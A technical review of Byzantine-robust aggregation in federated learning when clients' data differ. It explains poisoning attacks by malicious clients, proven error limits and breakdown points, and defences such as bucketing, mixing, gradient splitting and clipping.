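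Plain averaging resists small values of ε. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* that ε must exceed the ratio of honest to malicious clients to reverse the average. With 20 honest and five malicious clients, ε must be above 4. At ε = 0.1, the average would still point in the same direction as the honest average and be 78% as long.

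### Why heterogeneity widens the spread

Both attacks become stronger when honest updates differ more. An honest update can differ from the overall gradient for two reasons: the client computed it from a random batch, and the client's full dataset differs from everyone else's. If we write σ² for the variance of the batch noise, the mean squared distance from the overall gradient is

σ² + ζ²

The second term, ζ², is the gradient dissimilarity, the mean squared distance between the honest clients' full-data gradients and their average. It is zero if every client has the same data distribution and enough data to represent it.

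Larger batches and client-side momentum reduce σ² but do not change ζ². In the earlier momentum example, σ was 1 and ζ was 0, so averaging over time could expose a malicious value that was off by 1. If ζ is also 1, the spread of honest values starts at about 1.4 and cannot fall below 1. The same malicious value is then no further from the average than a typical honest one, however long the clients average their gradients.

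The difference matters most near the end of training. *Fall of Empires* proved that attackers can reverse the median when the true gradient is small compared with the spread of honest gradients. With 13 honest and 12 malicious clients, the attack works once each component of the gradient is below about 0.29 times its standard deviation. The overall gradient shrinks towards zero at the optimum, but individual clients' gradients need not. In the earlier example of client drift, the two clients' gradients at the best shared value average to zero, but they are +3 and −3 even without batch noise.

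*A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a variant of Krum with 30% malicious clients, the combined gradient is guaranteed to point the right way as long as the true gradient is more than about 3.2 times √(σ² + ζ²). With a larger ζ², this guarantee ends earlier in training. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so Krum may still work beyond that point.

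Differences between clients' data can also make an attack harder to prepare. Malicious clients with unusual data will make poor estimates of the mean and spread of the honest clients' gradients if they have only that data. In Karimireddy and colleagues' non-IID experiments, the malicious clients had the whole training set and estimated both from the honest gradients, so the results apply to a well-informed attacker.

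### What each attack assumes the attacker knows

Label flipping is the attack that requires the least knowledge, because a malicious client never has to see another client's update. On a dataset with ten classes, each malicious client changes every label y to 9 − y, so a 3 becomes a 6, and then trains normally on the false labels.

Label flipping is less precise than the other attacks. According to *Fall of Empires*, it probably produces malicious values on both sides of the honest ones, which the median can tolerate. An effective attack against the median would put all the malicious values on one side.

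Heterogeneity can make even a simple attack like label flipping effective. In a non-IID test by Karimireddy and colleagues, two of the 20 clients flipped their labels, and Krum selected a malicious update almost every time. A likely reason is that the malicious clients could draw on the entire dataset, while each honest client had examples of only one or two digits. The malicious updates may therefore have been more alike than any group of honest ones.

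Optimised poisoning attacks need much more information. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's Min-Max attack, which Yue and colleagues describe, starts from the average of the honest updates and moves as far as possible in a chosen direction. The only limit is that the malicious update must be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.

Differences between clients' data loosen that limit. Suppose honest updates differ from their average in unrelated directions and by about the same distance r. Two of them are then about 1.4r apart, and a malicious update can move a distance r from the average without breaking the limit. If differences between clients' data double r, attackers can move their update twice as far.

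| Attack | What malicious clients send | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Updates from training on false labels | Only their own data |
| A little is enough | The honest average, shifted by a fraction of the spread | The honest mean and spread; their own data may be enough if the data is IID |
| Inner-product manipulation | The honest average, reversed and rescaled | The honest average |
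| Mimic | A copy of one honest update | The target's update, and the others' to choose a good target |
| Min-Max | The honest average, moved as far as the limit allows | All the honest updates |

Yue and colleagues note that some researchers argue studies exaggerate the danger of these attacks by giving the attacker too much information. A malicious phone would not normally see what thousands of other phones send in the same round. This objection applies least to label flipping. It is also weaker if the attacker can intercept traffic to the server or estimate the honest average from the clients it controls.

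### Do the failures persist in newer systems?

Xu and colleagues' method, Byrd-NAFL, leaves the aggregation rule unchanged and adds momentum at the server. The clients send ordinary gradients, and the server combines them into one gradient g with a robust rule. It then applies Nesterov's momentum, a standard way of speeding up gradient descent:

u ← βu + g

w ← w − η(βu + g)

Here u is a decaying sum of the combined gradients, β controls how quickly old ones fade and η is the step size. Clients need not store anything between rounds, which suits devices that take part irregularly. The design also avoids the drift between clients' running averages that client-side momentum can cause on non-IID data.

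Xu and colleagues' analysis shows that the aggregation rule determines how much error remains, and that no momentum setting can lower that error.

Their non-IID experiments compare training methods and use Krum as the default rule. They split MNIST among 500 clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, and CIFAR-10 among 40 clients with a parameter of 0.5. Between 20% and 40% of the clients were malicious.

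On MNIST, two methods with client-side momentum lost much of their accuracy under the mimic attack. On CIFAR-10, Byrd-NAFL beat the second-best method under the same attack by 13.77 percentage points with 20% malicious clients and by 10.17 points with 30%. But on MNIST, a client-side method did better than Byrd-NAFL when 30% of clients reversed the sign of the honest average, and another server-side method did better under the mimic attack with 40% malicious clients.

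The results do not show that client-side momentum is a poor choice with every rule, since Krum is especially sensitive to differences between clients. Karimireddy and colleagues also found that momentum alone was not enough against the "a little is enough" and inner-product manipulation attacks on non-IID MNIST, but they recommend combining it with other measures.

The inner-product attack in Xu and colleagues' non-IID comparison was also relatively easy for Krum to resist. They set the attack's strength to 10, and *Fall of Empires* had already found that Krum withstands the attack at high strengths but fails at low ones. Their comparison did not include the "a little is enough" attack.

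They used it in a separate MNIST test, which combined Byrd-NAFL with different aggregation rules. They do not state whether the clients' data differed, so the test shows which weaknesses remain but not how much heterogeneity adds to them:

- Krum collapsed under "a little is enough". Under inner-product manipulation it stayed at the level of random guessing for about 700 steps and then reached only about 85% accuracy. It withstood Min-Max and the related Min-Sum attack.
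- The trimmed mean and Bulyan collapsed under both "a little is enough" and inner-product manipulation. Bulyan also collapsed under Min-Max and, near the end of training, under Min-Sum.
- Plain averaging withstood only inner-product manipulation.
- Centred clipping reached high accuracy under all four attacks, although it was slower than Krum under Min-Max and Min-Sum.

Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan are still vulnerable to the attack that Baruch and colleagues used against them in 2019. Centred clipping has the best record so far, but Yue and colleagues found an attack that also defeats it.

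One study compared defences on three non-IID tasks with 30 clients, and no existing defence did best throughout. Two tasks used image datasets with label skew, and the third used movement recordings from 30 people, who move differently. Centred clipping, which uses past momentum as its reference point, failed completely on all three tasks against an attack called relocated orthogonal perturbation. The attack exploits this reference point. Malicious clients track the honest clients' momentum and send an update at a chosen angle to it, so that part of the update pushes the model perpendicular to that momentum.

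A defence that resists two attacks separately can also fail when they happen together. FreqFed, which groups similar updates and averages the largest group, withstood inner-product manipulation and an attack that plants specific errors in the model. Its grouping step failed when half the malicious clients used one attack and half used the other.

Yue and colleagues responded by running several rules in every round and keeping the result with the lowest loss on 100 examples held by the server. This avoided the worst failures in most of their tests, but it requires the server to have suitable data. They also designed an attack, Trapsetter, which did 5 to 15% more damage than the other attacks they tried.

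## How much error can no aggregation method avoid?

A better aggregation rule might avoid the failures described so far. But when honest clients' data differ, some error is unavoidable for every method that judges clients only by their updates, because an honest client with unusual data and a malicious client pretending to have such data can send exactly the same updates.

### Two situations that look the same

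Suppose a fraction δ of the clients report the gradient a for one parameter, and all the others report 0. There are two possible explanations:

- Everyone is honest, and the minority has different data. The correct average is δa.
- The minority is malicious. All the honest clients report 0, so the correct average is 0.

The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so a given method returns the same answer in both. The two correct values are δa apart, so any answer is at least δa/2 from one of them, and its squared error in that case is at least δ²a²/4.

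With δ = 0.2, the minimum is 0.01a². For example, if five of 25 clients report 10 and the rest report 0, the correct value is 2 if everyone is honest and 0 if the five are malicious. Plain averaging returns 2 and the median returns 0, so each is exactly right in one case and has a squared error of 4 in the other. An answer of 1 has a squared error of 1 in both cases. No method can guarantee less, even by choosing its answer at random, because the two squared errors average at least 1 for any answer.

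The minimum error grows with a, so attackers benefit from sending a very large value. They are limited by how much honest clients are assumed to differ. If honest gradients were never as far apart as 0 and 10, the server could rule out the first explanation and ignore the minority.

We can therefore write the minimum in terms of the gradient dissimilarity ζ². If everyone is honest, ζ² = δ(1 − δ)a², which is 16 in the example. Substituting this into δ²a²/4 gives δζ²/(4(1 − δ)), which is at least δζ²/4.

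### More training does not remove the limit

A server that watches the clients for thousands of rounds might seem to have a better chance of identifying the attackers. In their paper on bucketing, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that it may not, by giving each client a loss function instead of a single number:

- The majority's loss is (μ/2)w².
- The minority's loss is (μ/2)w² − aw, with a = ζ/√δ.

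The best shared value is w = √δ·ζ/μ if everyone is honest and 0 if the minority is malicious. In every round, the malicious clients send exactly what honest clients with the second loss would send. Their histories are therefore identical, so client-side momentum does not help detect them. Whatever model the training produces, the squared gradient of the honest clients' average loss is at least δζ²/4 in one of the two cases.

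For instance, let δ = 0.1 and ζ = μ = 1. The two best values are about 0.32 and 0, so the final model is at least 0.16 away from the correct one in one of the cases. Larger batches, more rounds and more computing power don't lower this minimum error.

The theorem is about the worst case, so the error on a particular dataset may be smaller. It also assumes that the server has no other source of information. Karimireddy and colleagues cite earlier methods that overcome heterogeneity when the server has the entire training set. These methods can suit a company that splits its own data among many machines, but not federated learning.

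### How close can a method get?

Karimireddy and colleagues also proved an upper bound. It applies to client-side momentum combined with any rule that meets their definition of a robust aggregator, where the constant c measures the rule's accuracy. Averaged over T rounds, the squared gradient of the honest clients' loss is at most of the order of

cδζ² + σ√((LF₀/T)(cδ + 1/n)) + LF₀/T

Here F₀ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, L is an upper bound on how quickly the gradients change with the model's parameters, and σ² is the variance of the batch noise.

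Training for four times as many rounds halves the second term and quarters the third. The first term doesn't depend on T or σ, so neither longer training nor larger batches reduce it. It is zero only if there are no malicious clients or if the honest clients' full-data gradients are always equal. The bound given earlier for IID data, which goes to zero as training continues, is the case ζ = 0.

The remaining error is of order δζ² in both the upper and lower bounds, where δ is the share of malicious clients and ζ² is the gradient dissimilarity, so no method can improve on this scaling in general. Doubling either quantity doubles the error.

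However, the constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart. For the geometric median with bucketing, the smallest c the proof gives is 16, so the first term is 64 times the lower bound of δζ²/4, before counting the proof's other constants. For Krum with bucketing, the smallest c is about 85. A method's actual error could therefore be much lower than its guaranteed bound.

The result also applies only when each client sends one momentum-smoothed gradient per round. FedAvg clients instead take many local steps per round, and the drift this causes is a separate source of error.

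### When honest clients agree at the optimum

The two-world argument works because honest clients' gradients can differ even where their average is zero, as in the earlier example of client drift.

An overparameterised model has more parameters than it needs to fit the training data, as many large neural networks do. Such a model can avoid this error if it can fit every honest client's data at once, because all the honest gradients then shrink to zero together. A malicious client that keeps sending a sizeable gradient becomes easy to identify near the end of training.

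To analyse this case, Karimireddy and colleagues replaced the fixed limit ζ² with one that shrinks along with the overall gradient:

mean of ‖∇fᵢ(w) − ∇f(w)‖² ≤ B²‖∇f(w)‖²

The mean is over honest clients, fᵢ is client i's loss and f is their average loss. If B² is below 1/(60cδ), the term cδζ² disappears from the upper bound. The other two terms remain, multiplied by 1/(1 − 60cδB²), and both go to zero with more training. This result requires an aggregation rule that becomes more accurate as the honest gradients approach each other, and centred clipping with a fixed radius does not meet this requirement.

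Karimireddy and colleagues write that sufficiently overparameterised models satisfy the condition and that it typically holds in realistic settings. Honest gradients may plausibly vanish together in a large network, but the theorem also requires B² to be very small. With 10% malicious clients and c = 16, the limit on B² is about 0.01, so the distance between an honest gradient and the average gradient would typically have to be at most about 10% of the average gradient's length.

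Clients with very different data are unlikely to agree so closely. Suppose ten honest clients send gradients of equal length r that are all at right angles to each other. Their average has a squared length of r²/10, and their mean squared distance from it is 9r²/10, so B² is 9, more than 800 times the limit. Even for a rule with c = 1, the limit would be only 0.17.

Their experiments support the idea behind the theorem. When they widened a neural network trained on non-IID MNIST, B² fell, and the wider networks reached a lower training loss despite the malicious clients. But B² can fall and still be far above the limit, so this trend doesn't show that the theorem applies to these networks.

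Karimireddy and colleagues argue that the limit on B² is not very restrictive in practice, because one can choose a smaller B² and compensate by adding a constant ζ² to the right-hand side. The theorem then applies to more problems, but the error of cδζ² returns, so training no longer provably reaches the optimum.

Overparameterisation also cannot eliminate error when two clients label the same input differently, because a model that gives one answer per input cannot fit both.

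### Disagreement that grows with the gradient

Putting both limits together gives a condition that Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, call (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity:

mean of ‖∇fᵢ(w) − ∇f(w)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇f(w)‖²

G² bounds the disagreement between clients that remains at the optimum, and the second term allows for more disagreement when the model is far from the optimum. When B = 0, G² is the same as ζ².

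They needed the second term because a uniform limit has to hold for every value of the parameters, and even least-squares regression can violate it. In their example, two clients fit a line through the origin with slope w, and each has one data point. Client 1 has the input 1 and the target 0, so its loss is ½w² and its gradient is w. Client 2 has the target 1 and the input 0, so the slope doesn't affect its prediction and its gradient is always 0.

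The average gradient is w/2, and the dissimilarity is w²/4. The dissimilarity is 1 at w = 2 and 100 at w = 20, so no fixed ζ² bounds it for every w. But it always equals the square of the average gradient, so the example satisfies the new condition with G = 0 and B = 1.

The same problem can have several valid pairs of G and B, with a smaller B² requiring a larger G². In the client-drift example, the dissimilarity is (w − 6)² and the squared average gradient is 4(w − 3)². The condition holds with G² = 12 and B² = 1, and also with G² = 18 and B² = 0.5.

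### Why half the clients may be too many

The breakdown point is the share of malicious clients at which no method can guarantee any finite error. It is one half if honest clients' data are alike, because an equally large malicious group could then pass for the honest one. Allouah and colleagues proved that under (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity it falls to

1 / (2 + B²)

For B = 1 the breakdown point is one third, and for B = 2 it is one sixth.

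A simplified version of their proof shows why. Suppose ten clients train a model with one parameter, and up to three of them may be malicious:

- Three clients have the loss ½(w − z)², which is lowest at w = z.
- Three clients have the loss ½w², which is lowest at w = 0.
- Four clients have data that is unaffected by w, so their gradient is always 0.

Either group of three could be the malicious one. If the second group is malicious, the best value for the honest clients is z. If the first group is malicious, the best value is 0. The server cannot distinguish these cases, so its answer will be wrong by at least z/2 in one of them. Since z can be arbitrarily large, the error has no upper bound.

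In the first case, three of the seven honest gradients are w − z and four are 0. Their dissimilarity is 4/3 times the square of their average, so B² = 4/3 and the formula gives a breakdown point of exactly 3/10. Three of the ten clients are attackers, and four of the seven honest clients have no information about w, so there are as many attackers as honest clients with information about w.

In this example, all the honest clients' gradients are zero at the honest optimum, so the condition holds with G = 0, as it would for an overparameterised model. Every aggregation method still fails, so agreement at the optimum is not enough and B must also be small. B does not have to be as small as the theorem on overparameterised models requires, though. With 10% malicious clients, impossibility begins only at B² = 8, whereas the proof with c = 16 requires B² to be below about 0.01. Much of this difference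 comes from the large constants in the proof.

Below the breakdown point, Allouah and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the squared gradient is at least

¼ · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

where f is again the number of malicious clients out of n. The fraction in the middle grows slowly at first and then very quickly as f/n approaches the breakdown point:

| B | Breakdown point | f/(n − (2 + B²)f) with 10% malicious clients |
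|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.125 |
| 1 | 33.3% | 0.143 |
| 2 | 16.7% | 0.25 |
| 2.8 | 10.2% | 6.25 |

They also derived an upper bound for gradient descent in which each client sends its full-data gradient and the server combines the gradients with an (f, κ)-robust rule. If κB² is below 1, the average squared gradient falls to at most κG²/(1 − κB²) as the number of rounds grows.

The smallest κ any rule could have is f/(n − 2f). With this value, the guarantee would apply up to the breakdown point, and its error would be four times the lower bound. Allouah and colleagues know of no rule that achieves this value exactly, although some come within a constant factor of it. Those rules have the best possible order of error, but their guarantee stops applying at a lower share of malicious clients.

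The choice of aggregation rule can greatly affect which values of B² are allowed. If five of 100 clients are malicious, the smallest possible κ would allow any B² below 18. For Krum, Bareilles and colleagues proved a bound on κ of about 6.2, which would allow only B² below 0.16.

Malicious clients may also slow training. The part of the upper bound that shrinks with more rounds is divided by 1 − κB², so with κ = 0.125 and B = 2, that part needs twice as many rounds to reach the same level. Whether a better method could avoid this delay is an open question.

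### How well does the theory match experiments?

Allouah and colleagues tested the lower breakdown point on MNIST with ten honest clients, each with images of only one digit. They added one to nine malicious clients that reversed the sign of their gradients. They trained a logistic regression model, and the server used Krum, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median, each after a step that mixes similar updates.

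All four methods failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. With ten honest clients, that means they withstood three malicious clients (23% of the total) but not four (29%).

A breakdown point of one quarter would correspond to B² = 2. However, the failure of four methods doesn't prove that every method would fail, since each may stop working before the theoretical limit. The experiment does show that "fewer than half" can be a poor guide to how many malicious clients a rule will tolerate when clients' data differ this much.

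Comparing the size of the error requires values for G and B, which Allouah and colleagues estimated for MNIST with a heuristic. The error bound based on both values was far smaller than the one based on a uniform limit, which was too large to be useful.

When each client's loss is convex, a formula is available:

B² = 2L_max/μ − 1

L_max is the largest curvature of any honest client's loss, and μ is a lower bound on the curvature of the honest clients' average loss (or the constant in a slightly weaker condition). The corresponding G² is twice the mean squared norm of the honest clients' gradients at the optimum.

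These values are easy to calculate for least-squares regression, so Allouah and colleagues used that task for their main comparison of theory with practice. They trained on mg, a small public dataset, with 20 honest clients and between one and 19 malicious ones, and compared the final training loss under several attacks with their upper bound. On a logarithmic scale, the measured and predicted errors rose similarly as the share of malicious clients grew. The prediction was most useful when that share was small. Above one quarter, the bound was uninformative because the predicted error was larger than the loss before any training.

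They attribute this to loose constants in the proof. Another possible reason is that the bound has to cover every attack, and the tests may not have included the most damaging ones. The predicted and measured errors can also follow similar curves on a logarithmic scale and still differ by a large constant factor. The theory is therefore better at predicting how the error changes than how large it will be.

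The formula for B² can also give too high a value, which understates the breakdown point. In the example with two clients and one data point each, L_max is 1 and μ is ½, so the formula gives B² = 3 and a breakdown point of 20%. The true B² is 1, which gives 33.3%. If L_max is ten times μ, the formula gives B² = 19, and the guarantee holds only when fewer than 5% of clients are malicious.

### Where G and B come from in regression

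*On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) derives G and B from a model of how clients' data are generated, rather than assuming their values. In the linear case, each honest client i has its own true parameters θᵢ*, and its targets equal θᵢ* times the inputs plus random noise. In every round, each client draws τ fresh samples and uses them to compute its gradient.

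The analysis assumes that every client's inputs have the same covariance, scaled to the identity matrix. In one dimension, this means the average squared input is 1. With unlimited data, client i's gradient at θ is 2(θ − θᵢ*). If two clients have true parameters of 1 and 3, their gradients are 18 and 14 at θ = 10, and 198 and 194 at θ = 100. The difference is always 4, so a uniform limit on it would be enough.

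Limited samples change this. Suppose the average squared input is 1.1 in the first client's batch and 0.9 in the second's. The gradients at θ = 10 are then 19.8 and 12.6, a difference of 7.2. At θ = 100 they are 217.8 and 174.6, a difference of 43.2. The disagreement now grows with distance from the optimum, which is the effect B represents.

Larger batches bring the sample averages closer to 1. Toso and colleagues proved that B² is of order 1/τ, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants of the problem, so quadrupling the samples per round reduces B² to about a quarter. For any fixed κ, a large enough batch therefore makes κB² small enough for their proof. Their upper bound requires enough samples, whereas Allouah and colleagues' requires a sufficiently accurate rule. The share of malicious clients must still be below one half.

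More data does not remove all the error, though. Apart from terms that shrink with more rounds or larger batches, the bound on the average squared gradient contains a term of order

κΓ

where Γ is the average squared distance between honest clients' true parameters. In this model, ζ² with unlimited data equals 2Γ. If κ is proportional to the share of malicious clients, the remaining error is again of order δζ², as in the two-world argument. Larger batches reveal each client's own parameters more precisely, but the server still cannot tell whether a client with unusual parameters is honest.

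The result is consistent with the breakdown point of 1/(2 + B²) because its assumption about the inputs excludes the examples that produce that breakdown point. In the ten-client example, four clients had no information about the parameter. In a regression, their inputs would all be 0, but the assumption requires an average squared input of 1.

Toso and colleagues point out that clients can often meet the assumption by rescaling their inputs, which is known as whitening. But if clients rescale separately, their parameters may come to differ. Suppose two clients' targets are both three times their inputs, and the average squared input is 1 for the first client and 4 for the second. After the second client halves its inputs, its targets are six times its inputs. The clients now appear to have different true parameters, so Γ is no longer zero.

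The batches may also have to be very large. In the linear proof, the required batch size τ is proportional to (R² + 1)², where R is the maximum length of an input. With d input variables scaled as the proof assumes, R² is at least d. For 100 variables, (R² + 1)² is at least about 10,000, which is then multiplied by a constant and a logarithmic factor. Toso and colleagues extend the analysis to nonlinear models, for which the required batch size grows with the number of parameters instead. For a large neural network, this could be far more data than a client has.

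A client would need that many new samples in every round, but a hospital or a phone usually trains repeatedly on the same records. Toso and colleagues leave fixed datasets to future work, along with local training steps, rounds in which only some clients take part, and groups of attackers that change over time. Their paper contains proofs but no experiments, so it is still unknown how large a batch would be enough in practice.

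## Which changes make aggregation work better on differing data?

A server that receives only updates cannot avoid an error of order δζ², but the classic aggregation rules often do much worse, even without attackers. Several methods recover much of the lost accuracy by changing the rule's inputs or how it treats unusual updates. Others give the server extra information or drop the requirement that one model suit every client.

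### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed mixing the updates before applying a robust rule:

1. The server shuffles the n updates at random.
2. It divides them into groups of s, called buckets, and averages each bucket. The last bucket may be smaller.
3. It applies a rule such as the median to the bucket averages.

Suppose seven honest clients send +1 and five send −1. The average is 0.17, but the median is +1. If the server randomly shuffles the clients into buckets of two and averages each bucket, a +1 and a −1 in the same bucket average to 0. The median of the six bucket averages is 0 in 85% of shuffles and 0.5 in the rest, much closer to 0.17 than the original median. The server reshuffles every round so that the same clients are not disadvantaged each time.

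Averaging the s updates in each bucket divides the expected squared distance between honest inputs by s. However, one malicious update contaminates its whole bucket. If three of 24 clients are malicious and s = 2, they can contaminate up to three of the 12 buckets, which raises the malicious share from 12.5% to 25%. This worst case occurs in about 87% of shuffles. In the rest, two of the malicious clients share a bucket. With s = 4, they could contaminate half of the six buckets.

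Karimireddy and colleagues prove that bucketing makes Krum and both medians robust aggregators if the bucket size times the fraction of malicious clients stays below a quarter for Krum and below a half for the medians. With 12.5% malicious clients, the proof therefore allows buckets of up to three for the medians but no bucketing for Krum. The error bound for the coordinate-wise median also grows with the number of parameters.

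They repeated their two non-IID MNIST tests with s = 2. The mimic attack again involved five of 25 clients.

| Rule | No attack: alone | No attack: with bucketing | Mimic: alone | Mimic: with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 89.90% | 93.27% | 37.33% | 53.15% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.36% | 95.59% | 64.27% | 78.60% |
| Geometric median | 82.60% | 97.34% | 78.93% | 91.17% |
| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.75% | 91.53% | 92.56% |

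Under the mimic attack, the geometric median with bucketing came within two points of plain averaging. Krum improved by 16 points but was still poor. It uses only one bucket, which represents at most two clients. The attackers could also contaminate five of the 13 buckets, well above the quarter that the proof allows.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

*Fixing by Mixing* averages similar updates instead of random ones. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. It then applies an ordinary robust rule to the n averages.

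In the earlier example, five honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and two malicious ones send 10. With f = 2, each average covers five updates. The five updates closest to any honest value are the honest ones, so each honest value becomes 1.04. Each 10 becomes (10 + 10 + 1.2 + 1.1 + 1.0)/5 = 4.66. The median of the new values is 1.04, which equals the honest average. Without mixing, the median was 1.1.

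Mixing is less exact when honest clients form separate groups. In the example with seven +1s and five −1s, if the server is set to tolerate two attackers, each average covers ten values. The +1s become 0.4 and the −1s become 0, so the median is 0.4, which is still much closer to the mean of 0.17 than the original median of +1 was.

Unlike bucketing, mixing does not increase the number of malicious inputs relative to honest ones, so it can be used with any f below n/2. It also avoids the risk of an unlucky random shuffle. But the server has to choose f and compare every pair of updates, which takes on the order of n²d operations. Malicious updates can also enter an honest client's average if they are closer to that client's update than other honest updates are.

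If a rule is (f, κ)-robust, adding mixing gives a new coefficient of at most

κ′ = 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

For Krum with 100 clients, the guaranteed coefficient falls from 6.1 to 0.6 if one client is malicious, and from 6.3 to 3.1 if five are. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* that this bound is an improvement only when δ is below κ/(8 + 9κ). That threshold is always less than one ninth, so when more than about 11% of clients are malicious, the evidence for mixing comes only from experiments.

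*Fixing by Mixing* tested 17 clients, four of them malicious, on MNIST with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.03% accuracy. Each accuracy below is the lowest across five attacks.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.19% | 36.10% | 70.07% |
| Geometric median | 57.86% | 39.83% | 75.27% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.48% | 42.80% | 75.20% |
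| Trimmed mean | 27.45% | 42.80% | 79.04% |

The table reports each run's best result during training, so it may not show a later collapse. Mixing was also not the best choice against every attack. Under the "a little is enough" attack, the geometric median reached 92.01% without mixing and 81.26% with it. But when the attack isn't known in advance, it makes sense to choose a method by its worst result across attacks.

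Mixing can still fail when client data differ very strongly. Wang and colleagues tested an inner-product attack with six malicious clients out of 20. The rules they combined with mixing failed once more than 80% of the training data was sorted by label, because honest updates then had malicious ones among their nearest neighbours. In a related test with half the data sorted, bucketing failed with more than four malicious clients out of 20. With buckets of two, five malicious clients can contaminate half of the ten buckets.

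### Gradient splitting

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting*, identified a dilemma in the existing rules. Rules that try to keep all the honest updates also let in malicious ones, which can hide among a model's many parameters. Stricter rules keep the attackers out but discard honest clients whose data the model needs. Their method, GAS, uses a robust rule only to decide which clients to include:

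1. The server divides the d parameters at random into p groups, which cuts each update into p short pieces.
2. For each group, it applies a robust rule to the clients' pieces to get a reference piece.
3. It scores each client by adding up the distances between its pieces and the reference pieces.
4. It averages the complete updates of the n − f clients with the lowest scores.

An inaccurate robust rule can still be useful because its output never enters the model directly. On FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset in which each of 3,597 writers is a client, the geometric median alone stayed below 6% accuracy under all six attacks. With splitting, it reached between 69% and 86%.

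The proof requires a base rule whose error is at most λ times the largest distance between honest updates. It bounds the remaining squared gradient by a quantity of order

(ζ²_max + σ²) · (1 + (n − f + 1)/p) · (1 + λ² + 1/(n − f)) · f²/(n − f)²

Here ζ²_max limits how far any single honest client's gradient can be from the average, and σ² is the batch noise. With 50 clients, ten of them malicious, the second factor falls from 42 with one group to 1.04 with 1,000 groups. The bound grows with f² instead of f, which is consistent with the lower bound of order δζ² because ζ² is the mean squared distance from the average, whereas ζ²_max describes the most unusual client. In the two-world example, the minimum error of δ²a²/4 is also proportional to δ² when a is fixed.

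In practice, more groups are not always better. On CIFAR-10, MultiKrum with splitting reached 55.07% with 100 groups, 63.86% with 10,000, and 57.70% with a separate group for each parameter.

Liu and colleagues also compared splitting with bucketing on CIFAR-10, with 50 clients, ten of them malicious, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. Splitting did better in 35 of 36 combinations of rule and attack. The largest gain was 11.6 points, but several were below half a point. When 15 clients used the "a little is enough" attack, five of the six rules reached only 31% to 40% accuracy even with splitting. The sixth, DnC, which removes outliers along the direction in which updates vary most, reached 60.14% with splitting and 57.28% without.

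Like Krum, the method can miss a large error in a single parameter. If honest updates differ from the reference by about 0.01 in each of a million parameters, and the server splits them into 10,000 groups of 100, an honest client's group distances add up to about 1,000. An error of 10 in one parameter raises that total by only about 10.

### BOBA: using the structure of label skew

The methods above make no assumption about why clients differ. BOBA, which Bao, Wu and He introduced in 2024, is designed for label skew. If photographs of a class look alike everywhere, a client with 85% cats and 15% dogs has an expected gradient of

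0.85 · g_cat + 0.15 · g_dog

where g_cat and g_dog are the average gradients for each class. All honest gradients then lie near the line segment between these two points. With ten classes, they lie near a nine-dimensional shape in a space that may have millions of dimensions.

BOBA first searches for the low-dimensional space that best fits the updates, leaving out those that fit worst. The server then uses a few labelled examples to locate each class in that space and works out the mix of classes each update implies. An update that implies an impossible mix, such as 120% cats and −20% dogs, cannot come from an honest client, so the server discards it and averages the rest.

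An honest client with only cat images is therefore no longer an outlier, and Bao and colleagues proved that the remaining error has the optimal order. A malicious client can still pretend to have only cat images, because an honest client could have sent the same update. The method also depends on label skew being the main difference between clients' data. If two hospitals' scanners produce different images of the same disease, there is no single gradient for that disease. Long local training causes a similar problem because each client computes its later gradients on a different model.

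### Clipping or discarding distant updates

With centred clipping, the server has to find a suitable radius. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) introduced Adaptive Robust Clipping (ARC), which sets a new limit in every round. The server sorts the updates by length and shortens the k longest to the length of the next one, where

k = ⌊2(f/n)(n − f)⌋

It then applies a robust rule. With 17 clients and f = 4, k is 6, so it cuts the six longest updates to the length of the seventh longest.

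This choice of k is always smaller than the number of honest clients, so if all honest clients send the same update, the limit is never below that update's length and the honest updates remain unchanged. A fixed limit of 1 would shorten these updates if their length were 5, causing an error even though the honest clients agree.

ARC assumes that the server has a valid f and a robust rule to apply after clipping. It preserves that rule's (f, κ)-robustness but adds a term of order f/(n − 2f) to κ. It has a better error guarantee if training starts from a good model, and its experimental benefits were largest with strong heterogeneity and many attackers. However, an honest client with rare data may have one of the longest updates, and clipping would then reduce that client's influence too.

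Wang and colleagues analysed another weakness of clipping, which is that a distant malicious update still adds a pull as large as the clipping radius to the average. In the seven-client example, centred clipping with a radius of 0.5 moved the result from 1.0 to 1.17 in one step. If the server repeats the step, the result settles at 1.24, where the pull of the two attackers balances that of the five honest clients.

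Their alternative, truncated-quadratic (TQ) aggregation, ignores any update beyond the radius τ:

v_new = v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v), summed over clients with ‖xᵢ − v‖ ≤ τ

Starting from v = 1.0 with τ = 0.5, the first step gives 1.03, and further steps approach 1.04, the honest average. The name comes from the loss this procedure minimises, which grows with the squared distance up to τ and is constant beyond it.

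Wang and colleagues proved that TQ is (f, κ)-robust for any δ below one half, with

κ = 4δ / (1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ)))

This gives a κ of 1 with 10% malicious clients, 4 with 20% and about 79 with 40%. A proof of the same coefficient for centred clipping extends that method's guarantee from 10% malicious clients to just under half. TQ therefore has no proven worst-case advantage over centred clipping. Both proofs use a radius that depends on the honest clients' true average and spread, which the server does not know.

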